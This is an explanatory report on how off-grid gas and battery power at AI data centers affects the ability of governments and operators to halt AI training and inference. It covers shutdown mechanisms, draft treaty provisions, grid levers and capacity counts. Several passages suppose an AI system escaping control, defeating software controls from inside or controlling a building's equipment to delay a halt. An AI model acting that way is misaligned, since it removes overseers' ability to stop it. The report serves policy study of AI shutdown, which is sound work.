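# How Off-Grid Power Changes the Feasibility of Halting AI

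## What it takes to halt AI, and where electricity comes in

Modern AI systems are programs that run on specialised chips, usually many thousands together in large buildings called data centers. Companies use the chips for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A halt is a stop to specified training or inference, ordered by an operator or government or required by an international agreement. It may cover one building or the whole world. It is usually a last resort for when all earlier safeguards have failed.

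A common reply to worries about AI is that somebody can always pull the plug, since chips cannot compute without electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this reply assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to machines within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Those conditions can hold, especially when a model runs on known infrastructure and its operators have rehearsed the shutdown. But a growing share of planned AI data centers will generate their own power, mostly from natural gas, so cutting off grid power may not stop them. How much this matters depends largely on the kind of halt intended.

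### Three kinds of halt, four tasks

The simplest case is an emergency stop at one known site, where the authorities want the machines off within minutes or hours. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives two examples: a data center running an AI system that no one controls, and one running an AI system that an attacker is using for a large cyberattack.

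A lasting moratorium on declared sites, where owners have told the authority where the sites are, has to hold for months or years across many facilities, probably in several countries. It may also have to be selective. Barnett and colleagues allow for a regime that lets some verified work continue, but a circuit breaker cuts power to permitted and prohibited work alike.

Halting AI also requires suppressing undeclared computing, meaning facilities that the owner has not reported to the authority entitled to know of them. Copies of an AI system that have spread to personal computers are even harder to suppress, and Barnett and colleagues doubt that shutting down such a system is technically feasible.

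Each of these halts requires somebody to find the computers, have authority over them, cut them off, and check that they stay off. For an emergency stop, almost all the difficulty is in having the authority and acting quickly. For a moratorium, it is in having authority across borders and checking for years. For undeclared computing, the computers have to be found before the other tasks can begin.

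Cutting the power directly accomplishes only one task, shutting the computers down. Electricity use also helps authorities find the computers and check that they have stopped, because a utility knows its large customers, and a meter that drops to near zero is a good sign that the chips it supplies are off. When a site leaves the grid, authorities lose both a way to shut it down and a source of information about it. For a moratorium or a search, losing the information may be more serious.

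The legal authority to halt AI depends little on where a data centre gets its electricity. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by the British Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let a minister direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, when an AI-related compromise of important networks poses a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular exercises. Because the authority applies to premises and systems, it would cover a site with its own gas turbines as well as one on the grid. As of 3 June 2026, the House of Commons had not considered the amendment. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones has proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national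 security*.

Legal power is of limited use without agreement on when to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. In practice, shutdown falls first to the operator. At OpenAI, responders must pause activity that monitoring has flagged unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

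### What a halt needs besides a switch

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, provide the most useful inventory of the mechanisms for halting AI. They start with three capacities an authority might need. The first is restricting training, for example by forbidding runs above a certain size. The second is restricting inference, to prevent misuse or to stop AI systems from automating AI research. The third is restricting post-training, the further work that makes a trained model more capable. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training come too late, so the authority has to control where people run it.

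The three researchers list 35 interventions under these capacities, in six groups, and rate the technological readiness of each. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means there are no working prototypes or important aspects remain undefined.

| Group | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
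| Chip location | Tracking chip shipments; periodic inspections of data centers; ongoing monitoring of them | Concentrating chips in declared data centers | Location tracking built into chips |
| Chip manufacturing | Spotting new chip factories; verified shutdown of factories | Controls on equipment and materials; factory inspections | Checking that new chips contain governance hardware to specification |
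| Compute monitoring | Setting compute thresholds; controls at the data center | Setting capability thresholds; deciding which data centers to monitor; chips fit only for inference | Controls built into chips; controls in software; limits on consumer hardware |
| Non-compute monitoring | Reporting of capabilities; outside evaluations; espionage; whistleblowers | Other safety and security inspections; in-house auditors | Automated auditors |
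| Limiting proliferation | Controlled access to models; limits on open release | Security for model weights; security for algorithmic secrets | Models that run only on specific hardware; models that resist further training |
| Research | Tracking key researchers; rules against AI research in models' own instructions | Defining and banning dangerous research; surveillance of research | None |

Fifteen of the 35 are rated high, twelve medium and eight low. These ratings are preliminary estimates and cover only technology. Espionage and the tracking of individual researchers both rate high, for example, but the ratings don't assess whether a government could or should do either on the scale of a treaty.

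The pattern in the table is more relevant to electricity than the paper itself is. The high-scoring measures are mostly old-fashioned work, in which people follow shipments and visit and watch buildings. Most of the low-scoring ones would let an authority act from a distance, above all through chips that report their own location or can't run without permission. Until such chips exist, a halt depends on knowing where the buildings are and being able to intervene there. Controlling a building's power is one of the few methods that work on today's hardware.

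Yet Barnett and colleagues give electricity a role in only two places. They mention electricity monitoring as one way to verify that a chip factory has shut down. In an appendix on emergencies, they also list shutting down parts of the electrical grid, along with electromagnetic-pulse weapons and pervasive cyberweapons, as an approach worth researching against an AI system that has spread beyond data centers. They consider shutting down systems still inside data centers relatively straightforward technically, but do not discuss how those data centers get their power.

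Barnett and colleagues then match the interventions to five plans for a halt, two of them their own. The first, "Last-minute Wake-up", begins with an emergency and proceeds to worldwide monitoring of computing. The second, a chip production moratorium, would stop the manufacture of new AI chips in the few dozen advanced factories that make them. It would not affect existing data centers, so how they get their power hardly matters to this plan. The other three come from earlier authors and rely variously on licensing, controls built into chips, and states threatening to sabotage each other's projects. All five need substantial control over chips, whether through tracking, monitoring of data centers or restrictions on manufacturing, and most depend on at least one intervention with low readiness. They want international tracking of AI hardware to start soon, because delay makes the job harder.

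### Units of power, energy and computing

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used, and is measured in watts. A kilowatt (kW) is 1,000 watts, a megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) page *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* gives the example of a 1 MW generator that runs at full output for an hour and produces one megawatt-hour (MWh). At half output it produces 0.5 MWh. By the same arithmetic, a 100 MW data center at full load uses 2,400 MWh a day.

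Anyone who wants to stop a site needs to know both the power (MW) and the stored energy (MWh) of any battery it has. The power determines whether the battery can carry the site's load, and the stored energy determines for how long. A 100 MW battery that holds 400 MWh can run a 100 MW site for four hours. A generator's capacity factor is its actual output over a period as a share of the maximum possible. A 100 MW plant that produces 1,200 MWh in a day has a capacity factor of 50 percent.

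Power figures for data centers count either the computing equipment alone or the whole facility, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of the whole facility's power to the computing equipment's is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, has data on 96 AI data centers with 15.1 GW of computing equipment and 19.6 GW of total capacity. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

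For computing the usual yardstick is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines it as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. The chip by itself draws up to 700 watts, according to MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). To get the demand on the whole site, Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies chip power by 1.82 for the other server and network equipment and then by the PUE, which averaged 1.14 at specialised AI facilities in 2023:

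700 W × 1.82 × 1.14 ≈ 1,450 W

A fair rule of thumb for hardware of the H100's generation is 1 to 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, so 100 MW would run about 70,000 to 100,000 of them. This overestimates the power that newer chips need. Microsoft's planned Fairwater site, at an estimated 5 million H100-equivalents and 3.3 GW, would use about 0.66 kW for each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's installed AI chips needed over 10 GW, which gives nearly the same ratio. In its projections for future systems, Epoch AI assumes that computing per watt improves by 26 percent a year, doubling in three years. At that rate, a regulation with a fixed limit in megawatts would allow twice as much computing after three years as on the day it took effect.

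Rules can avoid this by using a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which the rule applies. The threshold may count chips, operations per second or total operations. Operations per second are a rate, like megawatts, while total operations are an amount, like megawatt-hours. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI also puts the capacity of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas at 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At that rate, the site could in theory perform as many operations as Grok 4's training took in 250,000 seconds, a little under three days. Real training takes longer because chips do not sustain their peak speed, but the calculation gives some idea of how little time an authority might have between noticing a large run and its completion.

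### From the utility line to the chips

A typical 100 MW data center has a substation, preferably with two independent feeds from the utility, according to the engineering firm HDR. Transformers in the substation reduce the incoming high voltage to a medium voltage, around 11,000 to 15,000 volts in the conventional Google design presented in *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026). Switchgear (banks of heavy switches and breakers) distributes this power across the campus to load centers at 480 volts. Each load center feeds about 3 MW of equipment, so a 100 MW site has thirty or more.

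From there the current usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery system that smooths out disturbances and covers short gaps in supply. It then enters the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers, where power supplies convert it to 54 volts of direct current for the electronics. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips takes over 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Epoch AI estimates that a facility's peak demand is 2.44 times the power its AI chips draw, so the chips account for only about two-fifths of the total. The rest goes to other electronics, cooling and losses.

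The standby generators, typically diesel, connect to this system at the medium-voltage stage, downstream of the utility. When the grid voltage goes outside the range the equipment tolerates, the UPS automatically takes over at once. If the voltage does not recover, the generators also start automatically and pick up the load, usually before the batteries run out a few minutes later. The site then generally stays on its generators for at least 20 to 30 minutes, because they have a minimum running time.

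Meier and colleagues explain that many AI training halls have no UPS for the computing equipment. The software periodically saves a snapshot of the work, called a checkpoint. If the power fails, the run loses only the work done since the last checkpoint and resumes from there when power returns. This makes a training hall easier to stop than a bank's data center, but also easy to restart. If an authority cuts the power to a forbidden run without also dealing with the stored checkpoint, the operator can continue the run later or on other machines.

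The effect of a switch depends on where it is along this path. If the utility opens the breaker on the incoming line, the generators pick up the load. If someone opens a breaker between the generators and the load centers, any UPS batteries keep the servers running for a short while. Some newer designs put batteries in the racks or in a power cabinet beside them, and there only a switch inside the hall stops the chips immediately. For a halt, an on-site disconnect means a switch, breaker or valve at the facility that cuts power to the computers whatever the source, so the utility's breaker does not qualify at any site with working generators.

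### Grid-tied, behind-the-meter and islanded

A grid-tied site draws power from the public electricity network. The data centers of Loudoun County, Virginia, for example, have a maximum load of about 4,250 MW on the network of the utility Dominion Energy.

Behind-the-meter power is generated on the customer's side of the utility meter. The plan at Stargate Abilene was to start with on-site gas generators and connect to the grid later for more power. A site can therefore have both behind-the-meter power and a grid connection, so knowing that a company is building its own power plant isn't enough to tell whether a utility could switch the site off.

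An islanded or off-grid site runs with no working connection to the public grid, whether for an hour or permanently. Engineers call it a microgrid if its generators, batteries and loads can run this way as one system. Some of those Virginia data centers briefly became islands on the morning of 22 July 2026. At 7:56 a conductor on a 230,000-volt line pulled loose from its fitting. The protective equipment isolated the fault correctly, but the voltage disturbance caused nearby data centers to move 2,970 MW of load to their own backup. The sudden loss of demand raised the grid voltage, which led a second group to leave the grid. About 3,800 MW left in total, the largest such event that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. Demand across PJM's whole territory fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW in about a minute (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). The customers moved their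 load back within 30 minutes.

An engineer who designs such systems wrote in Power Magazine that in a transfer of this kind the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". Nobody had ordered a halt in Virginia, and backup diesel is meant for short outages. But for the first few minutes, a government-ordered cut at the utility's breaker would affect the servers in much the same way.

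## Three views of what off-grid power does to a halt

A site that uses its own gas turbines as its main supply, and not as backup like the generators in Virginia, can keep its servers running after the utility cuts its power, for as long as gas arrives. People disagree about what this means for a halt. Some who work on AI safety see the grid as a means of control that governments have neglected, and private generation as a way around it. Others think a halt depends on controlling chips and buildings, so the source of the electricity matters little. Some people in energy policy and investment think companies should be free to build their own supply, partly because they don't trust politicians with the power to shut it off. The three groups rarely respond to each other, and the advocates of private power mostly aren't thinking about halting AI.

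### The grid as a neglected lever

Hardly anyone has written directly about using electricity to halt AI. The existing writing is informal, little more than forum posts, and no study seems to have tested the idea. Its more careful supporters claim only that it deserves investigation.

In *Ulrik Horn's Shortform*, Horn, a self-described expert on the grid, argues for acting quickly. He points out that many government agencies already regulate electricity heavily and that their rules rarely make even the local news. Laws such as California's SB 53 attract far more attention but are, in his view, mostly aspirational, while a grid rule can have a physical effect. A government could require a "kill switch" at data centers for the sake of grid health, without mentioning AI. The military, which cares a lot about the grid, could have access to the switch.

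Horn puts electricity at about 25 percent of the cost of a data center, which looks much too high for one full of AI chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the capital cost of each H100 at $45,000, or $11,250 a year over four years, and its electricity at 5 percent of that, around $560 a year. Horn's argument still holds, because a chip can't compute without power, whatever the power costs. But the lower figure means that operators could more easily afford to escape a halt by using private power. An operator that paid double for its electricity would add only about 5 percent to its annual hardware cost.

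Justifying the switch by grid health creates a bigger problem. Events like the one in Virginia give regulators a good reason to want control over large sites on the grid. But a permanently islanded site can't disturb the grid in that way, so this reason doesn't apply to the sites where the utility can't cut power with its own breaker.

The wider version of the argument includes other levers besides cutting the power. A large data center usually needs a connection agreement, studies of its effect on the grid, new equipment and several permits. Each step gives an authority a chance to ask questions or set conditions. The table lists the main kinds of lever and what would remain of each at an islanded site.

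| Lever | At a grid-tied site | At an islanded site |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The connection application asks who owns the site, who its main customers are and whether it will train the most advanced models | No application to a utility; permits for land, building and air pollution remain |
| Verification | The utility withholds power until auditors confirm the answers | Building and safety inspectors can still withhold approval |
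| Conditional access | Operators that comply get a faster or firmer connection | Public land, loans and quick permits can still serve as rewards |
| Monitoring | The utility's meter shows growth beyond the declared load | Works only if the law requires a meter on the generators |
| Emergency curtailment | The utility cuts the supply on a government order | Nothing to cut |
| Physical shutdown | The operator must have a manual switch that software cannot override | Unchanged, if the duty applies to the building |
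| Rules on private generation | Backup generators must stop on the same order | The main electrical lever left |

Five of the seven weaken or disappear when a site leaves the grid. The other two, which are rules about buildings and generators, still apply, and a government could impose them without involving a utility.

At least one utility already ties the terms of a grid connection to what the customer's computers do. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's public utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency miners with 50 kW or more of equipment. It can make them cut demand to 5 percent of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A customer that applied for another use but is found to be mining faces different connection costs. These rules are meant to manage the grid, but an AI rule could take the same form.

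Energy controls also tend to fail for different reasons than other controls. Smugglers can defeat chip tracking, a capable AI system might defeat software controls from the inside, and competition can weaken a company's own safety rules, but none of these reconnects a breaker that a utility worker has opened by hand. Suppose chip controls and grid controls would each fail in one case out of five. Both would fail in only one case out of 25 if the failures are independent, but in one out of five if the same circumstances defeat both.

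Private generation complicates this calculation. When an AI system gets out of control at a law-abiding company's grid-tied site, the failures are probably close to independent. But somebody who smuggles chips to escape a halt would buy generators too, so the second control adds little against them. Private generation also weakens the hope that physical dependence would slow down a hostile AI system by forcing it to secure electricity, cooling and staff cooperation before it acts openly. An islanded site still depends on people and usually on fuel, but the people now work for the operator or its suppliers.

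Supporters know about the bypass and want to extend the rules to turbines, large batteries, fuel contracts and private transmission lines. They have reason to hurry, because pressure on grid connections seems to make data centers leave the grid faster. pv magazine's *Energy storage reshapes data center siting amid US regulatory pressure* (2025) lists a Texas law that lets utilities disconnect large noncritical users in a grid emergency among the reasons for choosing grid-independent designs with storage. The storage trade press has an interest in that story, but investors reacted the same way in August 2026. When Texas governor Greg Abbott unexpectedly paused grid connections for data centers, shares in traditional power plant operators fell and shares in companies that make engines and turbines for separate generation rose, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

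Supporters of the plan list many ways it may fail. Officials may decide that unlikely catastrophes don't justify the cost, or weaken the rules until they have no effect. A power cut may take down hospital or banking systems in the same building. A government may use the powers for censorship or to favour some companies over others. Grid operators can't judge whether an AI model is dangerous, so another agency would have to do it. These problems exist whether or not anyone builds a private power plant. Off-grid generation adds another, and it is the only one that could make cutting grid power useless even when everyone in government does their job well.

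### Control of chips and buildings

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes a much more detailed case for paying little attention to the power source. It is a full draft treaty with commentary, written at the same institute as Barnett and colleagues' work. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and approves and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the limit.

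None of the draft's fifteen articles deals with how a data center gets its electricity. The rules apply to what Scher and colleagues call a covered chip cluster. This is roughly any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, whether the chips are in one place or networked together. Every such cluster must be in a facility that the government has declared to the coalition. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely. Governments would keep a register of the chips, update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. The coalition would monitor the sites continuously, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic.

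Article VII contains the provision closest to a halt. If the coalition's technical body decides it can't verify what some hardware is doing, that hardware must be turned off, and inspectors or another approved method must continually confirm that it stays off. As with the British amendment, this duty applies whatever the source of the electricity, and an inspector can check the racks in person at any site.

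The size of the clusters also favours this approach. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because so few chips would take impractically long to reach the banned level of training. At half of its peak speed in a low-precision number format, an H100 performs about 989 × 10¹² operations per second:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

A cluster of 100,000 would reach that point in under three hours. But 16 H100-equivalents, at 1.5 kW each, draw only 24 kW, about as much as twenty American homes. Electricity rules for large loads often start in the tens of megawatts, around a thousand times higher. Anyone enforcing the treaty's limit through the power supply would have to look for a 24 kW load.

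Chips are also far easier to cut off than electricity. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Electricity has no such bottleneck, since a company can generate it almost anywhere with a gas supply or enough open land.

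Scher and colleagues propose power monitoring to help find sites. They consider it very useful for international verification of clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but give it no role for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. They assume that a large site needs transmission lines visible from space, but a site that generates its own power may not need them.

Article VII relies on governments to make their own companies switch off, so the difficulty comes when a government or a company refuses. If a government refuses, the other members would try sanctions and then what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. If a company defies its own government, the mildest response depends on the site's power source. At a grid-tied site without working generators, the government can cut the supply without entering the building.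 At an islanded site, it has to persuade the operator, stop the fuel or go in. The duty to shut down is the same at both sites, but the power source may greatly affect how much force is needed to enforce it.

The draft has other gaps. Inspecting a suspected site requires the consent of every member of the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself and leave the other to rely on its own intelligence agencies. Governments get 120 days to find and consolidate all covered clusters, but the smallest ones are expected to take until the second year, according to the appendix on methods. Chips that stop working without regular approval from several governments would avoid many of these problems, and the power source would then hardly matter. But Scher and colleagues think secure on-chip mechanisms need another two to five years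 of development.

They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and propose building up to it in stages. For now, officials in an emergency would have only the powers that national law gives them. That is a point in favour of the grid, where the physical means of disconnection already exist.

### Freedom to build private power

Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, and Glen Lyons set out the most developed proposal for private power, Consumer-Regulated Electricity, in a Cato paper. It would let a private utility sell electricity to data centers and factories without permission from state or federal economic regulators. The utility must have no electrical connection to the public grid, and its customers must be businesses that sign up voluntarily and can manage their own risks. A company can already legally generate its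 own power, but under the proposal one private grid could serve many companies, so an AI developer wouldn't have to run a power plant.

The main attraction of off-grid power is speed. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla puts the wait for a grid connection at seven years. In *AI's energy crisis has a fix* (2026), he counts more than 2,600 GW of proposed projects in the queue, over twice the total capacity of the existing grid. By IFP's figures, leaving a chip idle for a year wastes $11,250 of hardware, about twenty times the chip's annual electricity bill. It therefore makes sense to pay a lot for power that comes sooner, and Fisher and Lyons report that companies in New Albany, Ohio, are doing so.

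Khosla wants companies to be able to build anywhere with cheap land and gas "without asking permission". *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) is less blunt, but it also lists lighter regulation among the initial advantages of leaving the grid, though it expects some rules to remain in many places. Some of these people have a financial or professional stake. Khosla was the first institutional investor in OpenAI and gains if AI data centers open earlier. Lyons led electricity policy and regulatory advocacy at ExxonMobil before retiring, according to the free-market energy blog MasterResource.

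The argument for off-grid power with the widest political appeal is that it protects other electricity customers from higher bills. When a regulated utility builds lines and power plants for a data center that never opens or closes early, its remaining customers usually pay, whereas investors in a private grid lose their own money. Fisher argues in *Don’t Want Data Centers Spiking Your Power Bill* that companies should build "at their own risk, on their own dime". Critics reply that large new customers could help pay for a grid that badly needs upgrades. Fisher accepts this in theory but says nobody can guarantee that the AI boom will last. The weight of this objection depends on whether utilities can make data centers pay for new equipment in advance.

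Fisher and Lyons also expect competition to improve the service. A regulated monopoly has capped profits and little risk of bankruptcy, so it tends to be cautious. A private utility would have to attract customers and could fail, which would give it a reason to experiment with advanced turbines, geothermal plants, small reactors or solar power with batteries.

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas brought the idea to Congress in January 2026 with the DATA Act. His office presented it as a way to lead in AI without raising energy costs for people in Arkansas (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). The *DATA Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would exempt "consumer-regulated" electricity suppliers from federal regulation. *Data Centers Use Lots of Electricity* (Reason, 2026) notes that the exemption lasts only while the suppliers stay unconnected to the grid. Fifteen conservative and libertarian organisations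 support the bill, according to *Coalition Letter in Support of Removing Federal Barriers to Off-Grid Power* (Energy Central). Some states have passed their own exemptions.

Other politicians would oblige companies to supply their own power, not just allow it. President Trump said in his 2026 State of the Union address that the major technology companies have an obligation to provide for their own power needs (Hitchcock, 2026, *Unpacking President Trump's Directive to Big Tech*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require new data centers to use power sources separate from the grid and give existing ones ten years to switch (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs*). An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner's series *Powering AI data centers with free market reforms*, which argues for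 deregulation, opposes any such requirement and a moratorium on construction.

The AI Now Institute's *Prohibit Off-Grid and “Behind-the-Meter” Power Generation* urges localities to ban these arrangements where they can, with a possible exception for renewable power. The debate is about bills, reliability and economic policy, but its outcome will largely determine how many AI sites a utility can switch off.

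Fisher (2026) is the most explicit about political control in *Tech Companies Need a Hedge Against Worrisome Grid Politics*. Data centers have critics in both parties, more than 230 groups have called for a national moratorium on building them, and some of the industry's detractors are likely to run for president. Fisher warns the industry to prepare for a president who wants to cut off its electricity, at a time when the federal energy regulator may be less independent. A company with no grid connection would be safe from that. Abbott's pause came six months after this warning, in a state known for welcoming industry. Fisher responded in *Texas Should Supercharge Private Grids* (2026) by urging Texas to build more private grids.

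The worry about abuse is serious for anyone who wants a halt to be possible, because a power to shut down dangerous AI would pass to every later government, including one that wants to punish a company for its politics. Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their treaty could serve authoritarian ends. They answer that superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people would be far more dangerous, and that narrow powers, transparency and shared international control would reduce the risk. Fisher's remedy is physical, so it stops a vindictive president from switching off a data center through the grid without depending on officials to respect limits. But it also stops everyone else from doing so in an emergency, when there is a good reason to.

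Still, private power and a duty to shut down are compatible in principle. Fisher and Lyons would leave private utilities subject to environmental, building and workplace safety law, and their exemption covers the electricity supplier, not the computers. A state could let a company build its own grid and still require an on-site disconnect. IFP suggests how a government might get companies to accept conditions. It would speed up permits and help finance power plants for AI clusters of at least 5 GW, and in return the companies would have to protect their models from foreign hackers. IFP wants to prevent theft, but a government could also ask for a tested shutdown procedure in return, since off-grid companies benefit from permits and finance too.

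### Five questions of fact

Part of the disagreement is about how far to trust governments with an off switch for AI, and no measurement will settle that. Much of the rest depends on five things people can investigate.

Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counted 59 data centers that plan to generate their own power. Their combined capacity would be about 90 GW, more than four times the total for the 96 sites in Epoch AI's data, but local opposition and doubts about reliability already threaten some of these plans. Latitude Media's *Developers say off-grid data centers won't be a huge part* reports that off-grid developers expect such projects to supply only a small fraction of new AI systems, and that customers of one developer, Joule, still want a grid connection as a "safety net". If the developers are right, cutting grid power would remain a useful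 way to halt AI computing at most sites. Sites that generate their own power could keep running through a cut, even if they had a backup grid connection.

The feasibility of a halt also depends on whether solar panels and batteries can power a large data center. A gas-fired site needs a continuous supply of fuel, usually through a pipeline that somebody else operates, so an authority may be able to cut off the gas instead of grid power, but a solar site has no fuel supply to cut off. IFP argues that expensive chips have to run around the clock, which takes either firm generation or enough storage. If storage on that scale is practical, an operator could run for long periods without outside suppliers, and supporters of energy controls would lose the fuel supply as their obvious substitute for the grid.

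A third uncertainty is how quickly an authority can stop a site whose location it knows. Past emergency power cuts show that utilities can disconnect customers fast, but stopping a data center with its own supply may require sending people there. If operators cooperate and have practised, this could add only minutes, and Scher and colleagues would be right to treat the power source as secondary. If the operator is hostile, or an AI system controls the building's equipment, the added delay could determine whether a halt comes in time.

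Off-grid power may also make undeclared sites harder to find. Leaving the grid removes the utility's records and possibly the transmission lines, but the generators, cooling equipment and waste heat remain. Chip sales and whistleblowers may also reveal a site. If this evidence is enough to find undeclared sites, off-grid power does little to weaken a moratorium. But if investigators have in practice relied on utilities to point them to suspicious buildings, losing that source is a serious problem, even if every known site has a working disconnect.

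Finally, dangerous work may not need large sites for much longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a task that takes 27,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years. This is why their treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. If the trend continues and small clusters become dangerous, electricity controls will miss them on or off the grid, and tracking chips will also become much harder. But if dangerous work keeps needing hundreds of megawatts, there will be relatively few places to watch, and whether each has its own power plant will matter much more.

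## How much AI computing runs off the grid

In late 2026, American data centers were running about 4.9 GW of their own gas-fired generators, enough for roughly 3 GW of computing equipment. Developers have announced more than twenty times as much. Much of the running capacity is at sites that have a grid connection or expect to get one, and the main counts give no separate figure for sites that have none.

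Published figures range from 2 GW to 186 GW, mainly because they measure different things. Some analysts count generators, some count the electricity a data center needs, and some count only the computing equipment. Some include every announced plan, while others include a plan only after somebody has ordered the machines. Almost all count behind-the-meter power, so their totals include sites with their own turbines whether or not those sites are disconnected from the grid.

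### What is running now

The most widely quoted figures come from Cleanview, a firm that sells data on energy projects. In *Bypassing the Grid* (June 2026), Cleanview's chief executive, Michael Thomas, counted 1,990 MW of generators operating at four sites: 1,498 MW at xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis, 360 MW at Stargate Abilene and 132 MW at a Vantage data center in Virginia. Cleanview goes through permits, company filings and press releases, then checks satellite images to see what is on site. Air permits are a better guide than press releases because they often list the exact turbine models.

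Thomas expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW of off-grid capacity by the end of 2026, and developers seem to have exceeded that before the year ended. Thomas reported in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) that by 21 October operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. A month later, MIT Technology Review gave Cleanview's figures as 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

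These numbers aren't quite consistent. Cleanview had 1.1 GW under construction in June, and four times that is 4.4 GW, not 15.8. Cleanview has probably changed what it counts. The new tracker records the status of each generating unit, while the June report used "under construction" both for 1.1 GW where the power plant itself was being built and for 7.8 GW where work on the data center had begun. Some of the growth in operating capacity may also come from better counting. One of the largest operating plants, at Novva's data center in West Jordan, Utah, started up with almost no media attention.

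SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers, gives a lower figure. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) expect about 3 GW by the end of the year, though elsewhere they describe the 3 GW as already running. But they count computing equipment, while Cleanview counts generators.

Converting one to the other takes two steps. An islanded site needs spare generators, because some are always down for repair or maintenance. Enverus, an energy data company, forecasts that American industrial sites will need 31.6 GW of generators to serve 25.5 GW of demand, a ratio of 1.24 (Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). At Epoch AI's 96 sites, cooling and electrical losses then bring total capacity to 1.30 times that of the computing equipment. So:

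4.9 GW ÷ 1.24 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 3.0 GW

The agreement is partly luck, since the ratio of generating capacity to computing equipment varies a lot between sites. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is planned to have 2.58 GW of gas engines for 1.4 GW of computing equipment, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Still, the two firms appear to describe much the same group of sites.

Three gigawatts of computing equipment would be about a fifth of the total at Epoch AI's 96 sites. Its share of the world's AI computing is lower, because there are other AI data centers. With cooling and losses, the equipment draws about 3.9 GW. At 1 to 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, that would run 2.6 to 3.9 million H100-equivalents, or more if the chips are recent.

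The grid still serves most data centers in the United States, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues in *US Grid Constraints* (2026), also from SemiAnalysis. They expect the country to add 21 GW of data center capacity in 2026, several times the capacity that now runs behind the meter. Aldern found in *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (2026) that very large "hyperscale" data centers use 10 percent or more of all electricity sold in at least four states. To halt AI computing today, a government could therefore still have utilities cut the main power supply to most American sites, though many would switch to backup generators.

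### What developers have announced

Cleanview's count of plans has grown quickly. In February 2026 it included 47 projects (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) with 56 GW of generation (Latitude Media). By June Cleanview had counted 59 data centers and about 90 GW. In August its figure was 97 GW for around 60 data centers, according to AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026), and by October it had counted more than 100 gas plants and over 115 GW.

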